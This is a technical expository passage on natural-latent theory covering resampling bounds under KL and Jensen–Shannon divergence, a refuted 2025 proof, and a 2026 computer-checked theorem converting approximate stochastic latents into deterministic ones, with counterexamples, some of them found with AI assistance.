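In the three-outcome example, D(P‖R) is about 1.72c, within the bound of 2c. The error after resampling, D(S‖R), is about 10.2c at c = 2⁻²⁰. The first divergence averages over P, while the second averages over S.

Chainability therefore doesn't make the refuted rule valid. It provides a distribution R near P in which X2 → X1 → Λ holds exactly, but it doesn't bound R's error on the other redundancy diagram. A proof that uses the resampled latent as its new starting point needs a bound on D(S‖R), which chainability doesn't provide.

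The argument extends to longer chains. If T is any distribution with the same observed marginal as P, imposing a redundancy diagram on T gives a distribution whose divergence from P is at most D(P‖T) plus P's error on that diagram. Each further step therefore adds at most one of the two original errors. If X1 and X2 have full support, alternating between the diagrams forever makes the latent independent of both observed variables. P's divergence from that limit is I(Λ;X), all of the latent's information about X, so a bound that did not grow with the number of steps would be a bound for the intersection property.

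Wentworth and Lorell had first conjectured a chain that imposes a redundancy diagram and then mediation, and their numerical test suggested a constant of 1. The same method proves the bound with that constant. The mediation product of S is S(Λ) · S(X1|Λ) · S(X2|Λ). The pair X2 and Λ has the same distribution under S as under P, so only the factor for X1 differs from P's mediation product. Replacing that factor adds at most D(P‖S) to the error, so the total is at most D(P‖S) plus the mediation error.

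Lorell found numerically that the most general version of the conjecture, for arbitrary graphs, is false. Three copies of one fair bit show how a constant of 1 can fail. The first diagram imposed has X2 → X3 with X1 unconnected, and P satisfies it with an error of one bit. The second is X2 ← X1 → X3, which P satisfies exactly. Imposing the first diagram makes X1 independent of the other two bits, and imposing the second then makes all three independent. P's divergence from the result is two bits, twice the sum of the errors. With n copies, and a first diagram that links all of them except X1, the divergence is n − 1 bits.

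A weaker bound does hold for two graphs over the same n variables:

final divergence ≤ second diagram's error + n · first diagram's error

The second product takes each of its n conditionals from the first product instead of from P. By the chain rule for KL divergence, each replacement adds at most the first diagram's error.

### A resampling step that does have a bound

An earlier construction by Wentworth and Lorell redraws the observed variables instead of the latent. For each i, it draws a new Xi′ from the distribution of Xi given all the other observed variables, and it uses the whole collection X′ as a latent. With three batches of die rolls, for example, one would infer the bias from the second and third batches and use it to simulate a new first batch, then do the same for the other two.

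The construction requires at least three observed variables and an existing latent Λ that is strongly redundant, meaning that once any one Xi is known, the other variables add at most ε_red bits about Λ. Let ε_med be the mediation error. The proof for three variables goes as follows.

1. By the chain rule, I(X2;X3|X1) ≤ ε_red + ε_med. The same holds for the other choices of variables.
2. X3′ has exactly the same joint distribution with X1 and X2 as X3 has, so I(X2;X3′|X1) obeys the same bound.
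3. It follows that leaving out any one observed variable loses at most 2(ε_red + ε_med) bits about X′. The stochastic theorem, with Λ as the mediator and X′ as the redundant latent, then gives I(X′;X|Λ) ≤ 9ε_med + 6ε_red. The blanket condition holds exactly because X′ is drawn from the observed variables alone.
4. Any single observed variable reveals nearly all that the three together reveal about Λ. Using this costs one more ε_red, so X′ is strongly redundant with an error of at most 9ε_med + 7ε_red. The same quantity bounds its mediation error.

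Tracking the mediation error more carefully in step 3, as in the earlier proof, lowers the 9 to 8. Wentworth and Lorell also tried the construction on 24 noisy measurements of one normally distributed quantity. That quantity had a strong redundancy error of 2.14 bits, and the constructed latent had an error of 2.13 bits, far below what the bound allows.

Step 2 is safe because it moves a bound between groups of variables that have identical distributions. But resampling Λ from X2 preserves only the joint distribution of X2 and the latent. The new redundancy error depends on the joint distribution of X1 and Λ′, which has changed.

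Wentworth and Lorell had not proved a version for two observed variables, though they expected one to exist. The 200-bit strings show that it does not. The latent Λ = X1 has errors that add up to 0.02 bits, but the redrawn X1′ is the same as Λ′, so X1′ alone gives X′ a redundancy error of more than one bit.

### Changing the measure to Jensen–Shannon divergence

At the end of October 2025, Lorell proved that resampling does preserve all the natural-latent conditions if one measures errors by Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two distributions U and V with average M = (U+V)/2, it is

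JS(U‖V) = ½ D(U‖M) + ½ D(V‖M)

Suppose a fair coin determines whether a sample comes from U or from V. JS(U‖V) is the number of bits the sample provides about the coin, so it is at most one bit. It is also symmetric, and its square root satisfies the triangle inequality.

Let ε₁ be the Jensen–Shannon error of X1 → X2 → Λ, the diagram that drawing from X2 makes exact. Let ε₂ be that of X2 → X1 → Λ and ε_med that of mediation. Lorell's bounds for Λ′ are:

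| Condition | Error after resampling from X2 |
|---|---|
| X1 → X2 → Λ′ | 0 |
| X2 → X1 → Λ′ | at most (2√ε₁ + √ε₂)² |
| X1 ← Λ′ → X2 | at most (2√ε₁ + √ε_med)² |

A simpler bound for all three is 5(ε₁ + ε₂ + ε_med). If every original error is at most ε, the bounds in the table give 9ε, the same factor as in the refuted theorem.

The proof follows the route of the old third step, from S to P to Q to R. The first distance is √ε₁, because JS(S‖P) = JS(P‖S), and the second is √ε₂. The third is at most √ε₁, because we get it from the distance between P and S by summing out X2. The mediation bound goes from S to P, then to P's mediation product, and then to S's. Of these equalities, only JS(S‖P) = JS(P‖S) has no counterpart for KL divergence. In the three-outcome example, D(P‖S) is 2c bits but D(S‖P) is infinite.

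In that example, the nonzero redundancy error is about 0.62c bits by the new measure, and the other redundancy error is about 0.56c bits after resampling. The old third step alone also proves a factor of 9 for squared Hellinger distance, because that part of the argument doesn't use the expansion.

A small Jensen–Shannon error guarantees less than a small KL error. For the 200-bit strings, the Jensen–Shannon error after resampling is about 0.006 bits, whatever their length, yet X2 provides more than one bit of information about Λ′ that X1 does not. An unexpected 200-bit match adds little more to this error than an unexpected one-bit match. Limiting how much information a variable adds, as the stochastic redundancy condition originally did, requires the KL error. A small KL error does guarantee a small Jensen–Shannon error, because the average M of U and V minimizes ½D(U‖M) + ½D(V‖M), and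 replacing M with V shows that JS(U‖V) is at most half of D(U‖V).

The Jensen–Shannon error also doesn't split into one term per variable as the KL error does, because the average of two products is generally not a product along either diagram. The proofs of the Frankenstein and stitching rules rely on that split, so they don't carry over. Long chains also get weaker bounds. Square roots of errors add, so k steps with error ε each give a bound of k²ε instead of kε.

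Lorell described the measure as somewhat ad hoc next to KL divergence and left open whether to adopt it everywhere. One reader objected that KL divergence should be asymmetric, because it measures the loss from using a false model when another distribution is true, and that anyone who wants symmetry probably needs a different tool. Another asked how this applies to subjective beliefs, where neither distribution is the true one. The first reader's objection at least identifies the difficulty with resampling, since S starts as an approximation to P and then replaces P as the distribution to be approximated.

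### Summing out the latent

Before turning to Jensen–Shannon divergence, Wentworth and Lorell considered keeping KL divergence but comparing only predictions about the observed variables. For a diagram whose product is Q(X,Λ), the error would be

D( P(X) ‖ Σ_λ Q(X,λ) )

Their reason was that a latent is internal to someone's model, so errors should ultimately concern what the model predicts about the world.

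This measure is useless for redundancy as it stands. Summing Λ out of P(X) · P(Λ|X1) gives back P(X), so the error is zero for every latent, even one unrelated to X1. Gillen and Harwood pointed this out, and the reply conceded that this form does not work for the redundancy conditions.

The problem with mediation is less obvious. Violations at different values of the latent can cancel when the latent is summed out. In the earlier example of two coins and a latent that records whether they match, the ordinary mediation error is one bit. The new error is zero, because summing the latent out of the mediation product gives two fair, independent coins, which is their true distribution. A reader raised this objection with agents in mind, since an agent that learns the latent's value and then predicts the observed variables would rely on the conditional independence that fails here.

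## From a stochastic natural latent to a deterministic one

In April 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof that every approximate stochastic natural latent has an approximate deterministic counterpart. They published their own proof that August, but it relied on the resampling bound that Gillen and Harwood refuted two months later. In August 2026 Lorell released a new proof, found with the help of AI and checked by computer. Later work has reduced the constant in that proof from 1,771 to 96.

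### What the bounty asked

Suppose some latent over X1 and X2 has mediation and stochastic redundancy errors of at most ε. Wentworth and Lorell offered their bounty for a proof that some latent, not necessarily the same one, has mediation and deterministic redundancy errors of at most a small multiple of ε. They would have accepted 2ε or 3ε. The bound had to hold for errors of any size and go to zero as ε does.

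Deterministic latents make the diagram proofs simpler and their bounds tighter, but deterministic redundancy is much harder to satisfy. Wentworth and Lorell recall basing an earlier paper on stochastic latents to keep it general, which left an "ugly and confusing caveat on everything". If the conjecture is true, a proof can use deterministic latents without losing that generality.

It is convenient to add up the three errors. For a latent Λ, let s(Λ) be the total with stochastic redundancy, and let d(Λ) be the total with deterministic redundancy:

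s(Λ) = I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Λ;X1|X2) + I(Λ;X2|X1)

d(Λ) = I(X1;X2|Λ) + H(Λ|X1) + H(Λ|X2)

Carol's two batches of 1,000 flips illustrate the conversion. The figures below come from a normal approximation. The first two rows give stochastic errors, and the others give deterministic ones.

| Latent | Mediation error (bits) | Sum of redundancy errors (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact bias | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
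| The bias plus random noise | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| A constant | 3.9 | 0 | 3.9 |
| The first batch's median | 2.9 | 0.06 | 3.0 |
| The first batch's number of heads | 0 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| That number, sorted into about 20 ranges | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.25 |

The noise in the second row is as large as the standard error of an estimate from one batch. Each range in the last row is about five standard errors wide, which is 77 heads near the middle. At this width, the deterministic total is about twice the total for the noisy bias. The conjecture is that for every distribution, some deterministic latent comes within a fixed factor of the best stochastic one.

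### The August 2025 argument

The proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* assumes that every combination of values has positive probability. It has four steps.

1. **Make one redundancy condition exact.** Resample Λ from X2 to get Λ′. The resampling bound was supposed to keep the other redundancy error below 9ε. It was also supposed to cover mediation, because redrawing Λ from X2 gives the same joint distribution as keeping Λ and redrawing X1 from X2. With X1 in the role of the latent, the mediation error takes the place of the second redundancy error.
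2. **Move to a Pareto-optimal latent.** This is a latent for which no error can fall unless another rises. Choose one that is at least as good as Λ′ on all three errors, which keeps the exact condition exact.
3. **Merge overlapping values.** If two values of the latent can both occur with the same value of X2, merge them. Once no overlaps remain, X2 determines the latent.
4. **Convert the last error.** Call the merged latent Δ. Since X2 determines it, H(Δ|X1) equals I(Δ;X2|X1), so the stochastic bound is also a deterministic one.

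If the bounds in step 1 held, the result would be a deterministic latent with errors of at most 9ε, 0 and 9ε. The three-outcome example showed that those bounds are false. Step 4 and the calculation behind step 3 do not depend on them.

That calculation concerns a latent that minimizes a weighted sum of the three errors, with weight a on mediation and weight c on I(Λ;X2|X1). Suppose its other redundancy error is zero, and that its values λ and λ′ can both occur with x2. Setting the derivatives to zero then gives, for every x1:

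(a+c) · log [ P(x1|λ) / P(x1|λ′) ] = c · log [ P(x2|λ) / P(x2|λ′) ]

The right side does not contain x1, so the ratio on the left is the same for every x1. Both distributions over x1 add up to 1, so the ratio must be 1. The two latent values therefore give identical predictions about X1, and merging them loses nothing.

There is a separate gap between steps 2 and 3, because a Pareto-optimal latent with one exact condition need not minimize any weighted sum in which a or c is positive. Let X1 and X2 be fair bits that differ 10% of the time, and let Λ be X2 flipped with probability 10%. One redundancy error is zero, and the other redundancy error and the mediation error are 0.21 bits each. Any latent that improves on Λ must also depend on the observables only through X2. Mrs. Gerber's Lemma, a standard inequality about noisy bits, implies that such a latent can lower either nonzero error only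 by raising the other, so Λ is Pareto-optimal. But both values of Λ can occur with either value of X2, so step 3 would merge them into a constant, which raises the mediation error from 0.21 bits to 0.53.

The calculation fails here because letting Λ depend slightly on X1 can lower the weighted sum of the other two errors in proportion to the change, while the error that starts at zero grows only with the square of the change. With any positive weight on the other two errors, a small enough change therefore lowers the total. Λ minimizes only the sums with a = c = 0, for which the equation above becomes 0 = 0. Even a valid resampling bound would not have completed the proof.

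In the discussion of the post, Wentworth and Lorell called the resampling step "load bearing" because numerically optimized latents often lacked the structure required for step 3. They also noted that the argument includes no procedure for finding the deterministic latent, since step 2 is only a claim that a suitable latent exists.

### Searching for a counterexample

After finding the flaw, Harwood and Gillen tried to prove or refute the conjecture themselves. They began with three deterministic latents that exist for every distribution. The total error is I(X1;X2) for a constant, H(X1|X2) for a copy of X1, and H(X2|X1) for a copy of X2. The smallest of these is therefore an upper bound on the lowest total error a deterministic latent can achieve.

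For two bits, they compared this limit with the best stochastic latent they could find. The largest gap, a factor of 1.818, occurs when X1 and X2 are fair bits that differ about 11% of the time. In that case, the constant and the two copies each have a total error of 0.5 bits.

No other function of the two bits does better. In a two-by-two table of the four pairs of values, any non-constant function changes value within at least two of the four rows and columns. If the bits differ with probability q, each such row or column adds h(q)/2 bits to the redundancy errors, where h(q) is again the entropy of a coin with bias q. The redundancy errors of every non-constant function therefore total at least h(q), which is 0.5 bits for q = 0.11.

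A stochastic latent can do better. Suppose that when the bits agree, it takes their common value with probability 95% and the opposite value with probability 5%, and that when they differ, it is a fair coin flip. Its redundancy errors are then 0.103 bits each and its mediation error is 0.070 bits, for a total of 0.275.

Harwood and Gillen showed symbolically that latents of this form are local optima when both bits are fair, but did not rule out a better latent elsewhere. When the bits differ more than a quarter of the time, the constant was the best latent they found of either kind. In searches over variables with three values each, the largest ratio found was about 1.79, though the optimizer often got stuck in local optima.

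The main idea for a proof was to show that every stochastic total is at least some fixed fraction of the smallest of I(X1;X2), H(X1|X2) and H(X2|X1). A reader's counterexample shows that this bound fails in general. Let X1 and X2 be strings of 2k random bits that agree on the first k and are independent on the rest. The shared half is an exact natural latent, so the lowest total is zero, but all three quantities equal k bits.

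They also tried to treat a stochastic latent as a random mixture of deterministic ones. Because KL divergence is convex, the average of the deterministic errors is an upper bound on the mixture's redundancy error, but the proof needs a lower bound. Known inequalities in the other direction gave a factor that grows without bound as one of the probabilities goes to zero. In January 2026 they suggested that an automated theorem prover might "crack it in the next year or two".

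### The August 2026 theorem

Seven months later, Lorell announced a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. It establishes the following statement:

There is a constant C such that, for every distribution over two variables X1 and X2 with finitely many values, some function Δ of X1 and X2 satisfies

d(Δ) ≤ C · s(Λ) for every latent Λ.

So the step from stochastic to deterministic latents survives approximation. Unlike the 2025 argument, the theorem does not assume full support. The same Δ works for every Λ, because a finite table of outcomes has only finitely many partitions and one of them has the smallest total. For two bits, there are 15 partitions to compare.

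The bounty limited each error separately. If all three stochastic errors are at most ε, their sum is at most 3ε, so each deterministic error is at most 3Cε. This bound is 5,313ε for C = 1,771 and 288ε for C = 96.

Some readers worried that an AI-written proof might establish something other than the intended theorem. One reader, who had already written an independent formal statement of the conjecture by hand, used Lorell's files to prove that version too. The reader also ran the proof through a checker designed to resist exploits of Lean.

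Lorell's numerical work suggested that the best constant is about 1.84. Another reader has since raised the lower bound to 1.948, so the best constant lies between 1.948 and 96. Lorell hopes to reduce the upper bound to between 2 and 5, and to find a simpler proof that constructs Δ explicitly.

Lorell published the proof only as code, so much of the reasoning is hard to follow, even though its conclusion is certain. Claude Opus 5, an AI model that reviewed an intermediate version with a constant of 698, listed the main tools. They include maximal correlation (the highest correlation that any function of X1 can have with any function of X2) and Hölder's inequality, which bounds the average of a product. These tools limit how strongly two variables can depend on each other without requiring a bound on what happens to a latent after resampling.

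The theorem makes the deterministic diagram proofs available to anyone with a good stochastic latent. Suppose Alice's latent Λ_A has a stochastic total of s(Λ_A). The theorem provides a Δ, and the earlier result that a mediator determines every redundant latent then gives

H(Δ|Λ_B) ≤ Bob's mediation error + 96 · s(Λ_A)

for any latent Λ_B that Bob might use. If Alice's total is 0.001 bits and Bob's latent is an exact mediator, he can work out Δ to within 0.096 bits, with no blanket condition.

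For larger errors, the constant factor is still too big for the theorem to be useful. Carol's noisy bias has a total of 0.62 bits, so the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with a total of at most 60 bits. A constant latent achieves 3.9 bits, and sorting the head counts into ranges achieves 1.25 bits. In general, the guarantee improves on a constant latent only if s(Λ) is less than 1/96 of the information that X1 and X2 share.

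### A shared label under approximation

When the two redundancy conditions hold exactly, the double Markov lemma implies that there is a label that each observed variable determines and that accounts for everything Λ reveals about them. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* identifies the most detailed such label, the block label, with the Gács–Körner common information. The new theorem gives an approximate label if Λ is also a good mediator.

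The Δ from the theorem is nearly determined by each observed variable, so what remains is to bound the information that Λ adds once Δ is known. Because Δ is a function of X1 and X2, conditioning on it cannot increase either of Λ's redundancy errors. The chain rule then gives

I(Λ;X1,X2|Δ) ≤ I(X1;X2|Δ) + I(Λ;X1|X2) + I(Λ;X2|X1)

This is the earlier bound for nearly independent observables, applied after conditioning on Δ. Adding the two deterministic redundancy errors to both sides gives

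H(Δ|X1) + H(Δ|X2) + I(Λ;X1,X2|Δ) ≤ d(Δ) + s(Λ) ≤ (C+1) · s(Λ)

So the double Markov lemma survives approximation with a constant of 97 if Λ's mediation error counts as one of the inputs.

No constant works for labels that are functions of the observables if the bound omits the mediation error. Let X1 and X2 be fair bits that differ with probability q. Let Λ copy X1 with probability p and otherwise be blank. Its redundancy errors are p · h(q) and zero. A constant label leaves p bits of Λ's information about the observables unexplained, while any other label has redundancy errors of at least h(q), by the table argument above. If p = h(q), the input error is h(q)² but the output error is at least h(q).

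At q = 0.001, for example, the input error is 0.00013 bits and the output error is at least 0.0114 bits, about 88 times as large. Smaller values of q make the ratio arbitrarily large. This is consistent with the new theorem because Λ is nearly always blank and so mediates poorly, with an error of almost one bit.

### Why the theorem adds the errors together

One reader disliked the sum in the theorem and wanted a stronger result, in which the deterministic latent has no more mediation error than the stochastic one and redundancy errors at most a constant factor larger. Claude Opus 5 found a counterexample to this version, using the latent just described but with q fixed and p going to zero.

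Λ's mediation error is (1−p) · I(X1;X2), slightly less than a constant's, which rules out the constant. Every other deterministic latent has redundancy errors of at least h(q), while Λ's redundancy error is only p · h(q). The ratio of their errors to Λ's is therefore at least 1/p, which grows without limit as p approaches 0.

A stochastic latent has this advantage because it can use a coin flip to choose between two deterministic latents and record the choice. Its errors are then weighted averages of theirs. The triples of errors that stochastic latents can achieve therefore form a convex set, while deterministic latents over finite variables give only finitely many points. *Assisted Common Information with an Application to Secure Two-Party Sampling* (2012) studies the same three quantities under the name "region of tension", to bound how efficiently two parties can securely generate correlated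 data. In its terms, Gács–Körner common information concerns latents whose redundancy errors are both zero, and Wyner's common information concerns exact mediators.

Claude suggested two weaker versions that its counterexample does not refute. One allows the deterministic latent's mediation error to be a constant multiple of the stochastic latent's. A different example refutes this version, in which V is a hidden fair bit and X1 and X2 are copies of V, each flipped independently with probability 0.45. V has zero mediation error, and its redundancy errors add up to 0.0143 bits. The deterministic latent must therefore also mediate exactly. A constant does not, because X1 and X2 are slightly dependent. Every non-constant function of X1 and X2 has redundancy errors totaling at least 0.9999 bits, about 70 times V's. This ratio grows without limit as the flip probability approaches one half.

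This example does not contradict the original theorem. X1 and X2 share only 0.00007 bits of information, so a constant has a smaller total error than V. The constant fails only the requirement that mediation be exact.

Claude's other suggestion is to multiply the mediation error by a weight w in both totals and ask for the same kind of bound. Lorell's theorem is the case w = 1, and it implies a bound for every other weight. Moving from weight 1 to weight w changes each total by at most a factor of w, or 1/w if w is less than 1, and only one of these changes weakens the bound. So the constant for weight w is at most C times the larger of w and 1/w.

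However, no single constant works for all weights. In the example with V, a weight of 10,000 raises the constant latent's total to 0.72 bits, while V's remains 0.0143, so the ratio is at least 50. With the best flip probability for each weight w, examples of this kind show that the constant must grow at least in proportion to √w. A proof that needs mediation to be much more accurate than redundancy must therefore accept a larger error bound when it switches to a deterministic latent.

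The reader who asked for the stronger version accepted the counterexample and is working on another weakened form, but has not yet stated it formally.

### More than two observed variables

Lorell's theorem covers two observed variables, each of which can be a whole group, such as a batch of die rolls. Claude warned that the method might not extend easily to more than two variables, because its main tools are specific to pairs.

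A reader has since produced a Lean proof for any number of observed variables, mostly with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6. The constant in the proof depends on the number of variables. The proof first covered only weak redundancy, in which the latent can still be recovered when any one variable is left out. The reader then extended it to strong redundancy, in which the latent can be recovered from any single variable, and to every level in between.
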